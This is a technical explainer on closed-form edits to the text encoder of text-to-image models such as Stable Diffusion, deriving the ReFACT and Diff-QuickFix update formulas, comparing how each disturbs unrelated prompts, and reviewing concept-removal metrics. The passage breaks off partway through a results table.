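# Editing the Text Encoder in Closed Form to Remove or Change Concepts in Text-to-Image Models

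## How a prompt becomes an image, and what an edit to the text encoder changes

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called the prompt. The usual example in research is Stable Diffusion, whose weights have been publicly available since 2022. Its two main parts are a text encoder, which turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and a denoiser, which uses those vectors to turn random noise into an image.

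People who run such a model sometimes want to change how it draws one concept, for example because a painter objects to imitations, a president leaves office, or a company wants no nudity. Retraining the whole model for each request would be slow and expensive, so researchers look for small changes to the weights of the finished model. A closed-form edit computes the new weights directly from a formula instead of training them by gradient descent. The edit can change the denoiser (a denoiser-side edit) or the text encoder (a text-side edit). The two main text-side methods are ReFACT and Diff-QuickFix. Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, changed what the encoder associates with phrases such as "The President of the United States". Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used Diff-QuickFix to remove objects and artists'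 styles and to update facts.

### From words to vectors

Stable Diffusion v1.4 passes a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" to the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The developers' model card, CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 4*, describes this text encoder as fixed and pretrained, meaning that the developers trained the denoiser to work with the encoder's output without changing the encoder's weights. The encoder has about 123 million parameters, compared with 860 million in the denoiser.

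A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It adds a start marker before them and an end-of-sequence token after them, then pads the list to a fixed length of 77. If each of the prompt's eight words is one token, the start marker is at position 1, "house" at 3, "Van" at 8, "Gogh" at 9 and the end-of-sequence token at 10, and padding fills the other 67 positions. "Gogh" is the last subject token, meaning the final token of the words that name the concept.

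A lookup table then replaces each token with its word embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that is the same in every prompt, and the encoder adds a vector for the position. The result passes through 12 blocks, each with two stages:

- Self-attention moves information between positions. Three matrices compute a query, a key and a value from each vector, and the match between one position's query and another's key sets how much of the other's value it takes in. A fourth matrix, $W_{out}$, transforms the mixture.
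- The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix, $W_{proj}$.

Each stage adds its output to the vector already at that position. Diff-QuickFix rewrites $W_{out}$ in the first block, and ReFACT rewrites $W_{proj}$ in one chosen block. The editing literature also uses "key" to mean the input vector that a weight matrix receives for a concept, and "value" to mean the output vector it returns. This usage is unrelated to the keys and values in attention.

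### The one-way mask

Self-attention in CLIP's text encoder lets each position take in information only from itself and earlier positions. So "Gogh", at position 9, can influence its own vector and those of the end-of-sequence token and all the padding. The vector for "house", at position 3, would be the same if the prompt named Rembrandt instead. In "a Van Gogh painting of a house", the painter's name comes before "house", so the vector for "house" can contain information about the painter.

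The end-of-sequence token has a special role because CLIP's training compared images with that token's vector alone. Arad and colleagues call it the only token able to gather information from the whole sequence, and they use it to set the target of their edit. But in Stable Diffusion the padding tokens after it can also gather information from the whole sequence, and the denoiser reads all 77 vectors. In a side experiment on ten validation edits, they restricted a denoiser-side edit to the end-of-sequence vector, and it carried over to 17% of related prompts, compared with 42% for the usual version, which includes the padding.

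Although the mask limits where a concept's information can travel, an edit acts at all 77 positions because each block applies the same matrix at every one. If an edit replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta$, the matrix's output at each position changes by $\Delta x$, where $x$ is the input vector there. A good edit makes $\Delta x$ large for "Gogh" and close to zero for everything else. If another word's input vector resembles that of "Gogh", the edit changes the output for that word too, even in prompts that never mention the painter. Later blocks then pass the change on to the positions that follow.

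### From vectors to image

The denoiser in v1.4 is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and then expands it again. It works on a compressed version of the image, with 64 by 64 positions for 512 by 512 pixels, and removes a little noise at each of a few dozen steps. A decoder then expands the result into pixels.

The text enters through 16 cross-attention layers. In each one, two matrices turn every text vector $c_i$ into a key $k_i = W_K c_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V c_i$. Each image position has a query $q$ and receives the weighted average

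$$\sum_{i=1}^{77} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \propto \exp\left(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{m}\right),$$

where $m$ is the length of the key vectors and the weights $a_i$ sum to 1. This is how Van Gogh's brushwork can end up on the house although the vector for "house" contains nothing about the painter: the image positions that draw the house also draw on "Gogh" and on the padding.

At each step the denoiser makes two predictions of the noise, one with the vectors of the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and one with those of an empty prompt ($\epsilon_\varnothing$). Classifier-free guidance combines them as

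$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing),$$

which exaggerates whatever the prompt adds. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, sets the scale $s$ to 7.5. To prepare the model for this, CompVis dropped the text conditioning for 10% of the training.

The edited encoder also processes the empty prompt, which consists only of the start marker, the end-of-sequence token and padding. An edit that changes the vectors for these tokens therefore affects every image the model generates. Guidance can also amplify an edit's unintended effect on an unrelated prompt. If the edit shifts that prompt's prediction by $\delta$ but leaves the empty prompt's prediction unchanged, the combined prediction shifts by $7.5\delta$, compared with only $\delta$ when both predictions shift by $\delta$.

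### What denoiser-side closed-form edits change

Denoiser-side closed-form edits leave the text encoder unchanged and rewrite $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced the first such method, TIME. It takes a source prompt ("a pack of roses") and a destination prompt ("a pack of blue roses"), and pairs each source vector $c_i$ with the destination vector $c_i^*$ for the same word. For each matrix it finds the $W'$ that minimizes $\sum_i \lVert W'c_i - Wc_i^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W' - W\rVert^2$. The first term makes the model generate blue roses from the source prompt, and the second keeps the new matrix near the old one. The second term penalizes change equally in all directions, so an edit that makes the model depict doctors as women may do the same for teachers. *Unified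 Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced UCE, which replaces that term with $\sum_j \lVert W'c_j - Wc_j\rVert^2$, a sum over an explicit list of concepts to preserve. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still includes UCE as a baseline, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on the UCE formula to produce sparse matrices.

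### Removing a concept and altering one

To remove Van Gogh's style, Basu and colleagues map "Van Gogh" to "painting". The edit succeeds if the style is gone, and nearly any ordinary painting can replace it. Changing a concept is more demanding. If an edit changes "The President of the United States" from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the image must show Biden, even when the prompt puts the president in a new setting, and "Donald Trump" should still produce Trump. That last condition applies to roles because the old content has its own name. When Arad and colleagues make "apple" look like an avocado, they edit the name of the old content itself, so there is no separate name that should still produce the old apple.

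Some concepts have no obvious replacement. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, point out that nudity often emerges from a combination of cues, such as posture and the amount of visible skin, and that it is unclear what to map it to. UCE maps nudity to the empty prompt. In all these cases the edit maps a phrase to something the model can already draw. Neither ReFACT nor Diff-QuickFix changes the denoiser weights that produce the old picture.

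### Measures

| Measure | What it is | Better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy | Share of images from the edited prompt that show the new content | Higher |
| Generalization | The same share for related prompts | Higher |
| Specificity | Share of images from unrelated prompts that keep their own content | Higher |
| CLIP score | Similarity between an image and a text, as measured by a CLIP model | Depends on the text |
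| FID | Distance between the statistics of generated and real images | Lower |
| Attack success rate | Share of test prompts for which an edited model still produces the erased concept | Lower |
| Unlearning accuracy | Share of images from prompts naming the erased concept that a classifier does not assign to it | Higher |
| In-domain retention accuracy | Share of images of other concepts of the same kind that the classifier gets right | Higher |
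| Cross-domain retention accuracy | The same share for concepts of another kind | Higher |

Orgad and colleagues took three measures from work on language models: efficacy, generalization (which they call generality) and specificity. Each is computed by using a CLIP model to check which of two texts an image matches more closely. For an edit that changes "The Prince of Wales" from Charles to William, Arad and colleagues generate images for "Prince Harry" and count an image as preserved if its CLIP similarity to "Prince Harry" is higher than to "Prince William". This specificity test detects drift toward the target of the edit, but a degraded picture of Harry can still pass.

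The choice of judge affects the numbers. Orgad and colleagues report a specificity of 90.13% for unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the TIME test prompts. Arad and colleagues, who used a larger CLIP model as judge, report 95.68% on the same prompts. They also report the geometric mean of generalization and specificity, which they call F1.

Papers use a high CLIP score between images and ordinary captions, usually from the COCO image collection, to show that the model still follows prompts, and a low score between images and the name of a removed concept to show that the removal worked. The scale also varies between papers. Unedited v1.4 scores 31.24 on COCO in one paper, 26.50 in another and 0.311 in a third, so only comparisons within a paper are very informative.

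The same holds for FID, which also detects local damage poorly because it averages over thousands of everyday scenes. In tests by Orgad and colleagues, TIME improved FID from 12.67 to 12.10, while specificity fell from 90% to 68%.

A text encoder trained to suppress a concept can resist some attacks better than others. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a text encoder to suppress nudity. An attack that adds tokens to the prompt succeeded 21% of the time, and one that inserts a learned vector as a new "word" succeeded 39% of the time.

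The last three measures in the table come from *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark that Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built from images covering 60 styles and 20 objects. They first fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.5 on these images and train a classifier to recognize each style and object. After a method removes Van Gogh's style, in-domain retention measures how accurately the model still draws the other 59 styles, and cross-domain retention measures the same for the objects. Unlearning accuracy is of little use without these two measures, because a model that draws only noise could score very well on it. In style removal, UCE and ESD, which fine-tunes the denoiser, both reach about 98% unlearning accuracy, but cross-domain retention is 48% for UCE and 94% for ESD.

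High unlearning accuracy also doesn't show that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the style. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compared edited models with models trained without Monet. When prompted for Monet, the models trained without him still produced a recognizable style of their own, a mixture of red and blue watercolors, whereas ESD produced fairly neutral images. This difference hardly matters to someone who only wants the imitations to stop.

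### Two open questions

Changing fewer parameters does not necessarily make a text-side edit safer for other prompts than a denoiser-side edit. ReFACT, on the text side, changes 0.24% of the model's parameters, while TIME, on the denoiser side, changes 1.95%. But every prompt passes through the matrix that ReFACT edits, and the resulting changes pass through the later blocks into all 16 cross-attention layers. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning the encoder's early layers directly could suppress a concept but often degraded images of other things.

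An edit to the text encoder may not survive if someone swaps or bypasses the encoder. An edited encoder can be moved to other generators built around the same one, which Lee and colleagues count as an advantage. But because the encoder can be swapped, anyone who has the weights can also put the original back. Some generators also have other encoders that the edit doesn't change, such as the second one that Podell, English and colleagues (2024) added to Stable Diffusion in *SDXL*.

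## The algebra of a single edit: ReFACT and Diff-QuickFix

ReFACT and Diff-QuickFix each pick one matrix $W$ in the text encoder, a key $k$ that represents the concept at that matrix, and a new value $v$ that the matrix should return for the key. A simple change that achieves this is

$$\hat{W} = W + r\,a^\top, \qquad r = v - Wk, \qquad a^\top k = 1.$$

Here $r$ is the gap between the new value and the current output, and the vector $a$ determines how much of $r$ the edit adds to the output for each input. For the key $k$, the new output is $\hat{W}k = Wk + r = v$. For any other input $u$, it is $Wu + (a^\top u)\,r$.

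At this matrix, then, the edit can only change an unrelated word's output by some multiple of the change meant for the concept. After an edit from Charles to William, "Prince Harry" may move part of the way toward William, the kind of drift that Arad and colleagues' specificity test detects. The condition $a^\top k = 1$ is a single constraint on $a$, which has hundreds or thousands of entries, so an editor can choose $a$ to keep the multiples for other words small. The two methods differ in how they choose $a$ and how they find $v$.

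### The key in ReFACT

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to change facts in language models, and ReFACT adapts it to CLIP. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W_{proj}$, as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. If the columns of a matrix $K$ are keys and the columns of $V$ are their values, a memory $W$ stores the pairs when $WK \approx V$.

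If all the keys were perpendicular, an editor could rewrite one pair without affecting the rest. In CLIP's text encoder, the MLP expands each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 before $W_{proj}$ brings it back to 768, so at most 3,072 keys can be perpendicular to each other. The encoder handles far more words, names and phrases than that, so some of their keys must overlap, and rewriting one pair will usually change the output for others.

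The key for a concept is the input to $W_{proj}$ at the last subject token. For "The President of the United States", this is the vector of 3,072 numbers at "States" after the MLP's non-linear function. Because of the one-way mask, the key depends only on "States" and the words before it. Arad and colleagues therefore run the encoder on several prompts that contain the phrase and average the resulting vectors into a single key, $k_*$.

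Meng and colleagues tested how much the averaging matters in the language model GPT-2 XL. They put random openings in front of the subject, ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10 tokens. Without the openings, the overall score on their benchmark of counterfactual edits dropped from 89.2 to 86.1. Adding openings of 50 tokens, or using sixty openings instead of twenty, made almost no difference.

### The value in ReFACT

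ROME finds the new value by minimizing a loss with two terms. If the edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the first term raises the probability that the language model gives Paris as its location. The second penalizes changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", to keep the edit from also changing what kind of thing the tower is. Meng and colleagues call that failure essence drift, and the second term doesn't fully prevent it. After a ROME edit that credited Microsoft with the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game in one sample as a standard for Microsoft Office.

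CLIP's text encoder does not predict words, so Arad and colleagues need a different loss. They leave all the weights alone, replace the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, run the remaining blocks, and read the output at the end-of-sequence token. Call this output $E_z(s)$, where $s$ is the source text, and let $E(x)$ be the unmodified encoder's end-of-sequence output for a text $x$. With a target text $t$ ("Joe Biden") and a set $N$ of contrastive texts, the loss has the form

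$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\log \frac{\exp\left(-d(E_z(s), E(t))\right)}{\sum_{x \in \{t\} \cup N} \exp\left(-d(E_z(s), E(x))\right)},$$

where $d$ is the L2 distance, meaning the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors. The contrastive texts are the source text itself and unrelated captions, 20 texts in all.

The fraction inside the logarithm behaves like a probability. Write $p_x$ for the share of text $x$ in the sum and $d_x$ for its distance. The gradient is then

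$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = (1 - p_t)\,\nabla d_t - \sum_{x \in N} p_x \nabla d_x.$$

Each step moves the output toward "Joe Biden" and away from the contrastive texts, especially the nearest ones. If $z$ starts as the MLP's original output, its distance to the source text is zero, so the source text dominates the sum and the first steps mainly push the output away from the old meaning. An unrelated caption has little influence unless the output moves toward it. Arad and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.05 and take at most 100 steps, stopping early if the target's share reaches 0.99. The final $z$ becomes the new value $v_*$.

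This procedure accounts for the later blocks, because the trial vector passes through all of them before the loss is computed. But the loss covers only the end-of-sequence vector, whereas the denoiser uses all 77 vectors. The vectors at "States" and at the padding positions also change, and the loss doesn't compare them with the corresponding vectors for "Joe Biden". The loss also doesn't limit the length of $v_*$, and a longer $r$ causes a larger disturbance for every word whose key overlaps with $k_*$.

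### Writing the value into the matrix

With $k_*$ and $v_*$ fixed, ReFACT uses ROME's insertion formula:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}, \qquad C = KK^\top.$$

$C$ is the uncentered covariance of the keys, up to a constant factor. It captures the directions in which the keys of ordinary text tend to lie. In the notation above, $r = v_* - Wk_*$ and $a$ is $C^{-1}k_*$, scaled so that $a^\top k_* = 1$.

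Among all matrices with $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, the formula gives the one that changes the outputs for the sampled keys $K$ least in the least-squares sense. We can derive it by writing $\hat{W} = W + \Delta$ and minimizing $\tfrac12\lVert \Delta K\rVert^2$ with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ for the condition. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the update. The condition $\Delta k_* = v_* - Wk_*$ then determines $\Lambda$.

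Meng and colleagues start from the stronger assumption that the original $W$ is already the best least-squares fit to a set of stored pairs, which would be hard to verify for a trained network. The derivation doesn't need this assumption. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) derive the same formula from the goal of preserving whatever outputs the matrix currently gives. So even if the MLP doesn't really work as a memory, the formula still gives the smallest change in the stated sense, though the edit may be less useful.

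The inverse of $C$ exists only if the sample contains enough independent keys. Gupta and colleagues give the requirement for GPT-2 XL as 6,400, the length of its keys, and for CLIP's $W_{proj}$ it would be 3,072. ROME's sample is much larger. Meng and colleagues ran Wikipedia articles through the model and collected 100,000 keys from every kind of token, not just names. Multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change the edit, because the constant cancels between $\Lambda$ and $C^{-1}k_*$. $C$ affects the edit only through how common each direction is in the sample relative to the others, so encyclopedia articles and image captions would protect somewhat different things.

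Only the insertion is closed-form. The search for $v_*$ uses ordinary gradient descent to optimize one vector of 768 numbers, without changing the weights. A whole edit took Arad and colleagues up to 2 minutes on an NVIDIA A40 GPU. A ROME edit of GPT-2 XL, with at most 20 optimization steps, took Meng and colleagues about 2 seconds on an A6000.

ReFACT changes 0.24% of the model's parameters, which are the 768 × 3,072 (about 2.36 million) entries of $W_{proj}$. But the update is the product of one column and one row, so 3,840 numbers are enough to describe it.

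That simple structure also makes it easy to find out what was edited. Someone with both the original and the edited weights can subtract one from the other, and every row of the difference is a multiple of $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this in language models. For a single ROME edit, the attack identifies the edited subject by scoring each candidate on the cosine similarity between its key and $k_*$. The same subtraction would work on a text encoder, so a company that publishes an edited model may also reveal whose name it edited.

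### Diff-QuickFix

Diff-QuickFix edits the output matrix $W_{out}$ of the encoder's first self-attention layer, where Basu and colleagues had located the concept by causal tracing. The user supplies pairs of captions, an original and a replacement. In one example, the edit replaces the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal.

1. The encoder processes the original caption as far as the first attention layer. The key $k_i$ is the input to $W_{out}$ at the last subject token, in this case "Tower". It is the mixture that attention has collected from "Tower" and the positions before it.
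2. The encoder processes the replacement caption in the same way, which gives a vector $k_i'$ at "Mahal". The original matrix turns this into the value $v_i = Wk_i'$.
3. A formula computes the new matrix from all the pairs.

ReFACT has to search for its value, whereas Diff-QuickFix copies the output that the layer already gives for the replacement. Diff-QuickFix needs no gradient descent, images or training data.

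The new matrix minimizes a ridge objective, a least-squares fit with a penalty on the size of the change:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{W}k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \hat{W} - W \rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat{W}\left(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\right) = \lambda W + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$, and therefore

$$\hat{W} = \left(\lambda W + \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^\top\right)\left(\lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i k_i^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

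The matrix to invert has 768 rows and columns, so inverting it takes little computation. Basu and colleagues report that each edit takes less than a second, about 1,000 times faster than methods that fine-tune the denoiser. $W_{out}$ has about 590,000 entries, a quarter as many as the matrix that ReFACT edits and about 0.06% of the parameters in the encoder and denoiser together.

With a single pair, the formula becomes much simpler. The first factor equals $W(\lambda I + kk^\top) + (v - Wk)k^\top$, so

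$$\hat{W} = W + r\,k^\top(\lambda I + kk^\top)^{-1} = W + \frac{r\,k^\top}{\lambda + |k|^2}, \qquad r = v - Wk.$$

The second step holds because $(\lambda I + kk^\top)k = (\lambda + |k|^2)k$. The edit again adds a multiple of $r$ to every output, now with $a = k/(\lambda + |k|^2)$. Since $a^\top k$ is slightly less than 1, the target condition holds only approximately, and the output for the edited key falls a little short of $v$.

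Because the value comes from the same matrix, $r = W(k' - k)$, and the edited layer has another description:

$$\hat{W}u = W\left(u + \frac{k \cdot u}{\lambda + |k|^2}\,(k' - k)\right).$$

The edit has the same effect as leaving the matrix alone and altering its inputs. The more an input resembles the key for "Eiffel Tower", the more of that key the layer replaces with an equal amount of the key for "Taj Mahal". If $k'$ is close to $k$, $r$ tends to be short, and every disturbance shrinks with it. All else being equal, replacing one tower with another should therefore disturb unrelated prompts less than replacing it with something whose key is very different.

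Using several captions for the same concept also changes the balance between the two terms. Suppose $N$ captions give nearly the same key and value. The pair then appears $N$ times in the sum, which is equivalent to using it once with the penalty $\lambda/N$. More captions therefore strengthen the edit and its side effects by the same proportion, even when they add no new information.

### How much another prompt changes

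For an input $u$ from another prompt, the two edits disturb the matrix's output by

$$\text{Diff-QuickFix: } \frac{k \cdot u}{\lambda + |k|^2}\;r, \qquad\qquad \text{ReFACT: } \frac{(C^{-1}k_*) \cdot u}{(C^{-1}k_*) \cdot k_*}\;r.$$

The fraction is the dose.

An example in two dimensions shows the difference. Let the edited key be $k = (1, 0)$ and another word's key be $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. Let $\lambda = 0.1$ and $C = I + 9uu^\top$. The matrix $C$ is the covariance of a sample with one key along each axis and nine copies of $u$, so $u$ represents a common word.

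With the ridge formula, the edited key receives $1/1.1 = 0.909$ of $r$, and $u$ receives $0.6/1.1 = 0.545$. For ReFACT's formula, the inverse is $C^{-1} = I - 0.9uu^\top$, so $C^{-1}k = k - 0.54u = (0.676, -0.432)$. The dot product of this vector with $k$ is 0.676 and with $u$ is 0.06, so the edited key receives all of $r$, and $u$ receives only $0.06/0.676 \approx 0.089$ of it.

A third key, $(0.6, -0.8)$, illustrates a drawback of this protection. It is exactly as similar to $k$ as $u$ is but points in a direction that is rare in the sample.

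| Input | Ridge formula (Diff-QuickFix) | Covariance-weighted formula (ReFACT) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edited key, $(1, 0)$ | $0.909r$ | $r$ |
| Common key, $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $0.545r$ | $0.089r$ |
| Rare key, $(0.6, -0.8)$ | $0.545r$ | $1.111r$ |

The ridge formula disturbs the two neighbors equally. The covariance-weighted formula disturbs the common one little, but the rare one even more than the edited key. This is a good tradeoff if most prompts resemble the sample, and it should help a model's scores on everyday captions. But if a little-known painter's name has an unusual key, this formula could disturb it more than the ridge formula would.

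Under ReFACT's formula, the size of the disturbance also depends on which of two neighbors the edit changes. In the example, editing the rarer $k$ disturbs the common $u$ by $0.089r$, while editing $u$ gives $k$ a dose of $0.06/0.1 = 0.6$. Edits to well-known concepts may therefore affect obscure neighbors more than the reverse. Under the ridge formula, the dose in the example is 0.545 in both directions.

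All of these numbers are fractions of $r$, which differs between the two methods because ReFACT finds its value by optimization in a middle block, while Diff-QuickFix copies its value in the first block. The example compares the two formulas as if $r$ were the same for both, so it can't establish that ReFACT as a whole protects other prompts better.

### What accounts for the difference

The formulas differ in two ways. ReFACT requires the edited layer to output the new value exactly, while Diff-QuickFix only penalizes deviations from it. And ReFACT measures damage by the change in the outputs for a sample of keys, while Diff-QuickFix measures it by the change in the weights.

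A third method helps separate the two. MEMIT, a successor to ROME for language models, combines ReFACT's measure of damage with a penalty like that of Diff-QuickFix. The general solution that Gupta and colleagues give for MEMIT reduces, for a single edit, to

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{\lambda + (C^{-1}k)\cdot k}.$$

Letting $\lambda$ shrink to zero turns this into ReFACT's formula, and replacing $C$ with the identity matrix turns it into Diff-QuickFix's. In every version, raising $\lambda$ weakens the intended change and the side effects by the same factor. In the ridge example, the ratio of the dose at $u$ to the dose at $k$ is 0.6 for any $\lambda$. If a single-pair Diff-QuickFix edit affects other prompts, raising $\lambda$ will weaken the edit without making it more selective.

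Gupta and colleagues compared the exact version (ROME) with the penalized version (MEMIT) in three language models, editing 1,000 randomly chosen facts one at a time in a single layer. Their overall scores were 89.57 for ROME and 89.51 for MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, and identical in GPT-J. The largest gap was 0.83 points, in Llama 2. These results agree with the algebra that making the new value exact matters little for single edits. That leaves the weighting by $C$ as the difference that matters, although their comparison doesn't test this because both methods use $C$.

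The two ways of measuring damage can be combined. For long sequences of edits to language models, *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) proposes a method that penalizes both changes to the weights and changes to the outputs for a set of anchor keys. It also penalizes errors in the new values instead of requiring an exact match.

### How strongly real keys overlap

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same dose for ROME and measured it in language models. They first put it into a form that is easier to interpret:

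$$\frac{(C^{-1/2}k)\cdot(C^{-1/2}u)}{\lvert C^{-1/2}k \rvert^2}.$$

Multiplying by $C^{-1/2}$ is called whitening. It stretches and squeezes the space so that the sampled keys are spread equally in all directions. Before whitening, two keys can look similar merely because nearly all keys share some component. Whitening shrinks that component, so the measured similarity better reflects what those two keys specifically have in common.

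They computed the dose for every pair among 128 subjects in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had a long tail of larger ones. Larger models had less overlap. In two Llama 3 models, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, but the angles between raw keys did not. Diff-QuickFix ignores $C$, so its edits work with the raw overlaps.

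In the first layer of four models, the dose between "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" was above 0.95, so an edit there that makes the model treat one as a native French speaker does the same for the other. Hu and colleagues think that such pairs are closely related in what the model knows about them. But they also found a dose of 1.00 in GPT-J between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which are products of rival companies. The names in each pair end in the same characters, and so probably in the same token. Since the key comes from the last subject token, and the first layer has mixed in little context, the shared ending could be enough to explain the overlap.

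These numbers may not apply to CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. But its text encoder is about the size of GPT-2 Small, in which Hu and colleagues found more overlap than in the larger models. Diff-QuickFix also edits the first block, where the keys depend most directly on the words.

### What this predicts for related prompts

Generalization and specificity both depend on how strongly a prompt's key overlaps with $k$. The overlap must be large for prompts that should follow the edit and small for those that should stay the same. Neither formula uses any other information about which prompts the user considers related.

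Because the mask is one-way, every prompt that begins "The President of the United States" has exactly the same key at "States", so the matrix makes the same change whether the president is waving or riding a horse. If other words come first, the key shifts. ReFACT partly addresses this by setting $k_*$ to the mean of the keys from the sampled prompts. Since the dose is linear in the input, its average over those prompts is exactly 1, though some receive more than the full change and others less.

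Unrelated prompts that end in the same words should be at risk. "A map of the United States" also has a key at "States", and in the first attention layer that key is a mixture of much the same words. ReFACT should do better here because it edits a middle block, where the encoder has had more layers to distinguish a president from a map. Full names that share a first or last name raise the same problem, and the overlap can depend on how the tokenizer splits a name.

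The edit should often fail on prompts that refer to the concept in other words. After Basu and colleagues replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower, and after they removed Van Gogh's style, "Starry Night painting" still produced it. But the Van Gogh edit also worked for "a house in the style of Dutch artist with one ear", which overlap explains less well because the prompt contains no part of his name. The words "in the style of" might be responsible, since they contribute to the key at the end of the phrase, but then the edit should also affect other artists.

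The ridge formula has a further weakness in the first attention layer. Each key there is a weighted average over the current and earlier positions, and softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every key contains some contribution from the start marker. If that shared part made up a fifth of the squared length of a typical key, and the remaining parts were perpendicular, every position in every prompt would receive a dose of about 0.2. A covariance-weighted edit would largely avoid this, because a direction that all keys share is common in the sample. Guidance limits the harm somewhat, because the empty prompt shares the shift.

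The start marker, the end-of-sequence token and the padding also need special attention in ReFACT. The formula protects them if they appear in the sample used to compute $C$. If the sample contains only ordinary words, how well the formula protects them depends on how similar their keys are to those of ordinary words.

### What the calculation leaves out

The doses are exact only for the output of one matrix at one position. In Diff-QuickFix, that output then passes through the first block's MLP and 11 more blocks, each with normalization and non-linear functions. These can damp or amplify a disturbance, and doubling the disturbance may not double its effect. ReFACT edits layer 7 or layer 9, so fewer blocks follow the edit. The search for $v_*$ takes those blocks into account for the source text. For all other texts, the formula limits the disturbance at the edited matrix but not in the blocks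 after it.

Attention also carries disturbances to later positions, so a word whose key is perpendicular to $k$ can still change if it follows a word whose key is not. The end-of-sequence token and the padding are the most exposed because they follow every word in the prompt.

The denoiser then turns the altered vectors into a picture, which may not change in proportion to them. A dose of 0.3 toward William could leave Harry's face unchanged, or it could produce someone else. We can use the algebra to rank prompts by how strongly an edit disturbs them at one layer, but it doesn't give a threshold at which the image changes.

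The algebra also doesn't explain why an edit succeeds. Diff-QuickFix makes the first attention layer respond to "Gogh" almost as it would to the replacement, but the encoder adds that response to the vector already at the position, which still contains the word embedding of "Gogh". The ridge formula doesn't guarantee that this embedding will have no effect on the later blocks. When Basu and colleagues applied the same formula to each of the encoder's other 11 self-attention layers, where the algebra is equally exact, the model kept generating the concept.

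## Closed-form edits to several layers or to the word embeddings

ReFACT and Diff-QuickFix each rewrite a single matrix, which causes two problems. The original word embedding, for example that of "Gogh", stays in the vector that later blocks receive, whatever the edited layer adds to it, and each new edit to the same matrix can disturb earlier ones. Later closed-form methods spread the change over several layers or edit the word embeddings, where the concept first enters the model.

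### EMCID: fitting each value to the picture

*Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced EMCID, which edits only the text encoder and can handle hundreds of concepts at once. Like ReFACT, it rewrites $W_{proj}$ in the encoder's MLPs and takes the key $k$ from the last subject token. It first finds a new value for each concept separately, then writes all the values into the weights together.

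The first stage starts from the current value $Wk$ and searches for an offset $\delta$ to add to it. One loss compares text vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{txt} = \lVert E_\delta(p) - E(\hat{p}) \rVert^2.$$

Here $p$ is the source prompt ("the US president"), $\hat{p}$ is the destination prompt ("Joe Biden"), and $E$ is the encoder's end-of-sequence output. The subscript means the encoder runs with $\delta$ added at the last subject token.

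A low text loss doesn't guarantee the right picture. Like ReFACT's loss, it ignores the other 76 vectors that the denoiser reads. It also counts every difference between two text vectors equally, although the denoiser may ignore some differences and respond strongly to others. Xiong and colleagues therefore add a loss that compares the denoiser's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{noise} = \mathbb{E}_{x_t,\,t}\,\lVert \epsilon(x_t, c_\delta(p), t) - \epsilon(x_t, c(\hat{p}), t) \rVert^2.$$

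Here $c$ is the full list of text vectors, $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, and $x_t$ is an image of Biden that the unedited model generated, with noise added for step $t$. The search minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{noise} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{txt}$ in 200 gradient steps, which take up to 92 seconds per concept on an RTX 4090 GPU. As in ReFACT, only the writing step is closed-form.

To see what each loss contributes, Xiong and colleagues made 100 edits at once, each replacing one ImageNet class with a similar one. They then measured how much an image classifier's confidence in the new class rose, and how much its confidence changed for classes they had not edited.

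| Loss | Gain for the new class | Change for unedited classes | Average |
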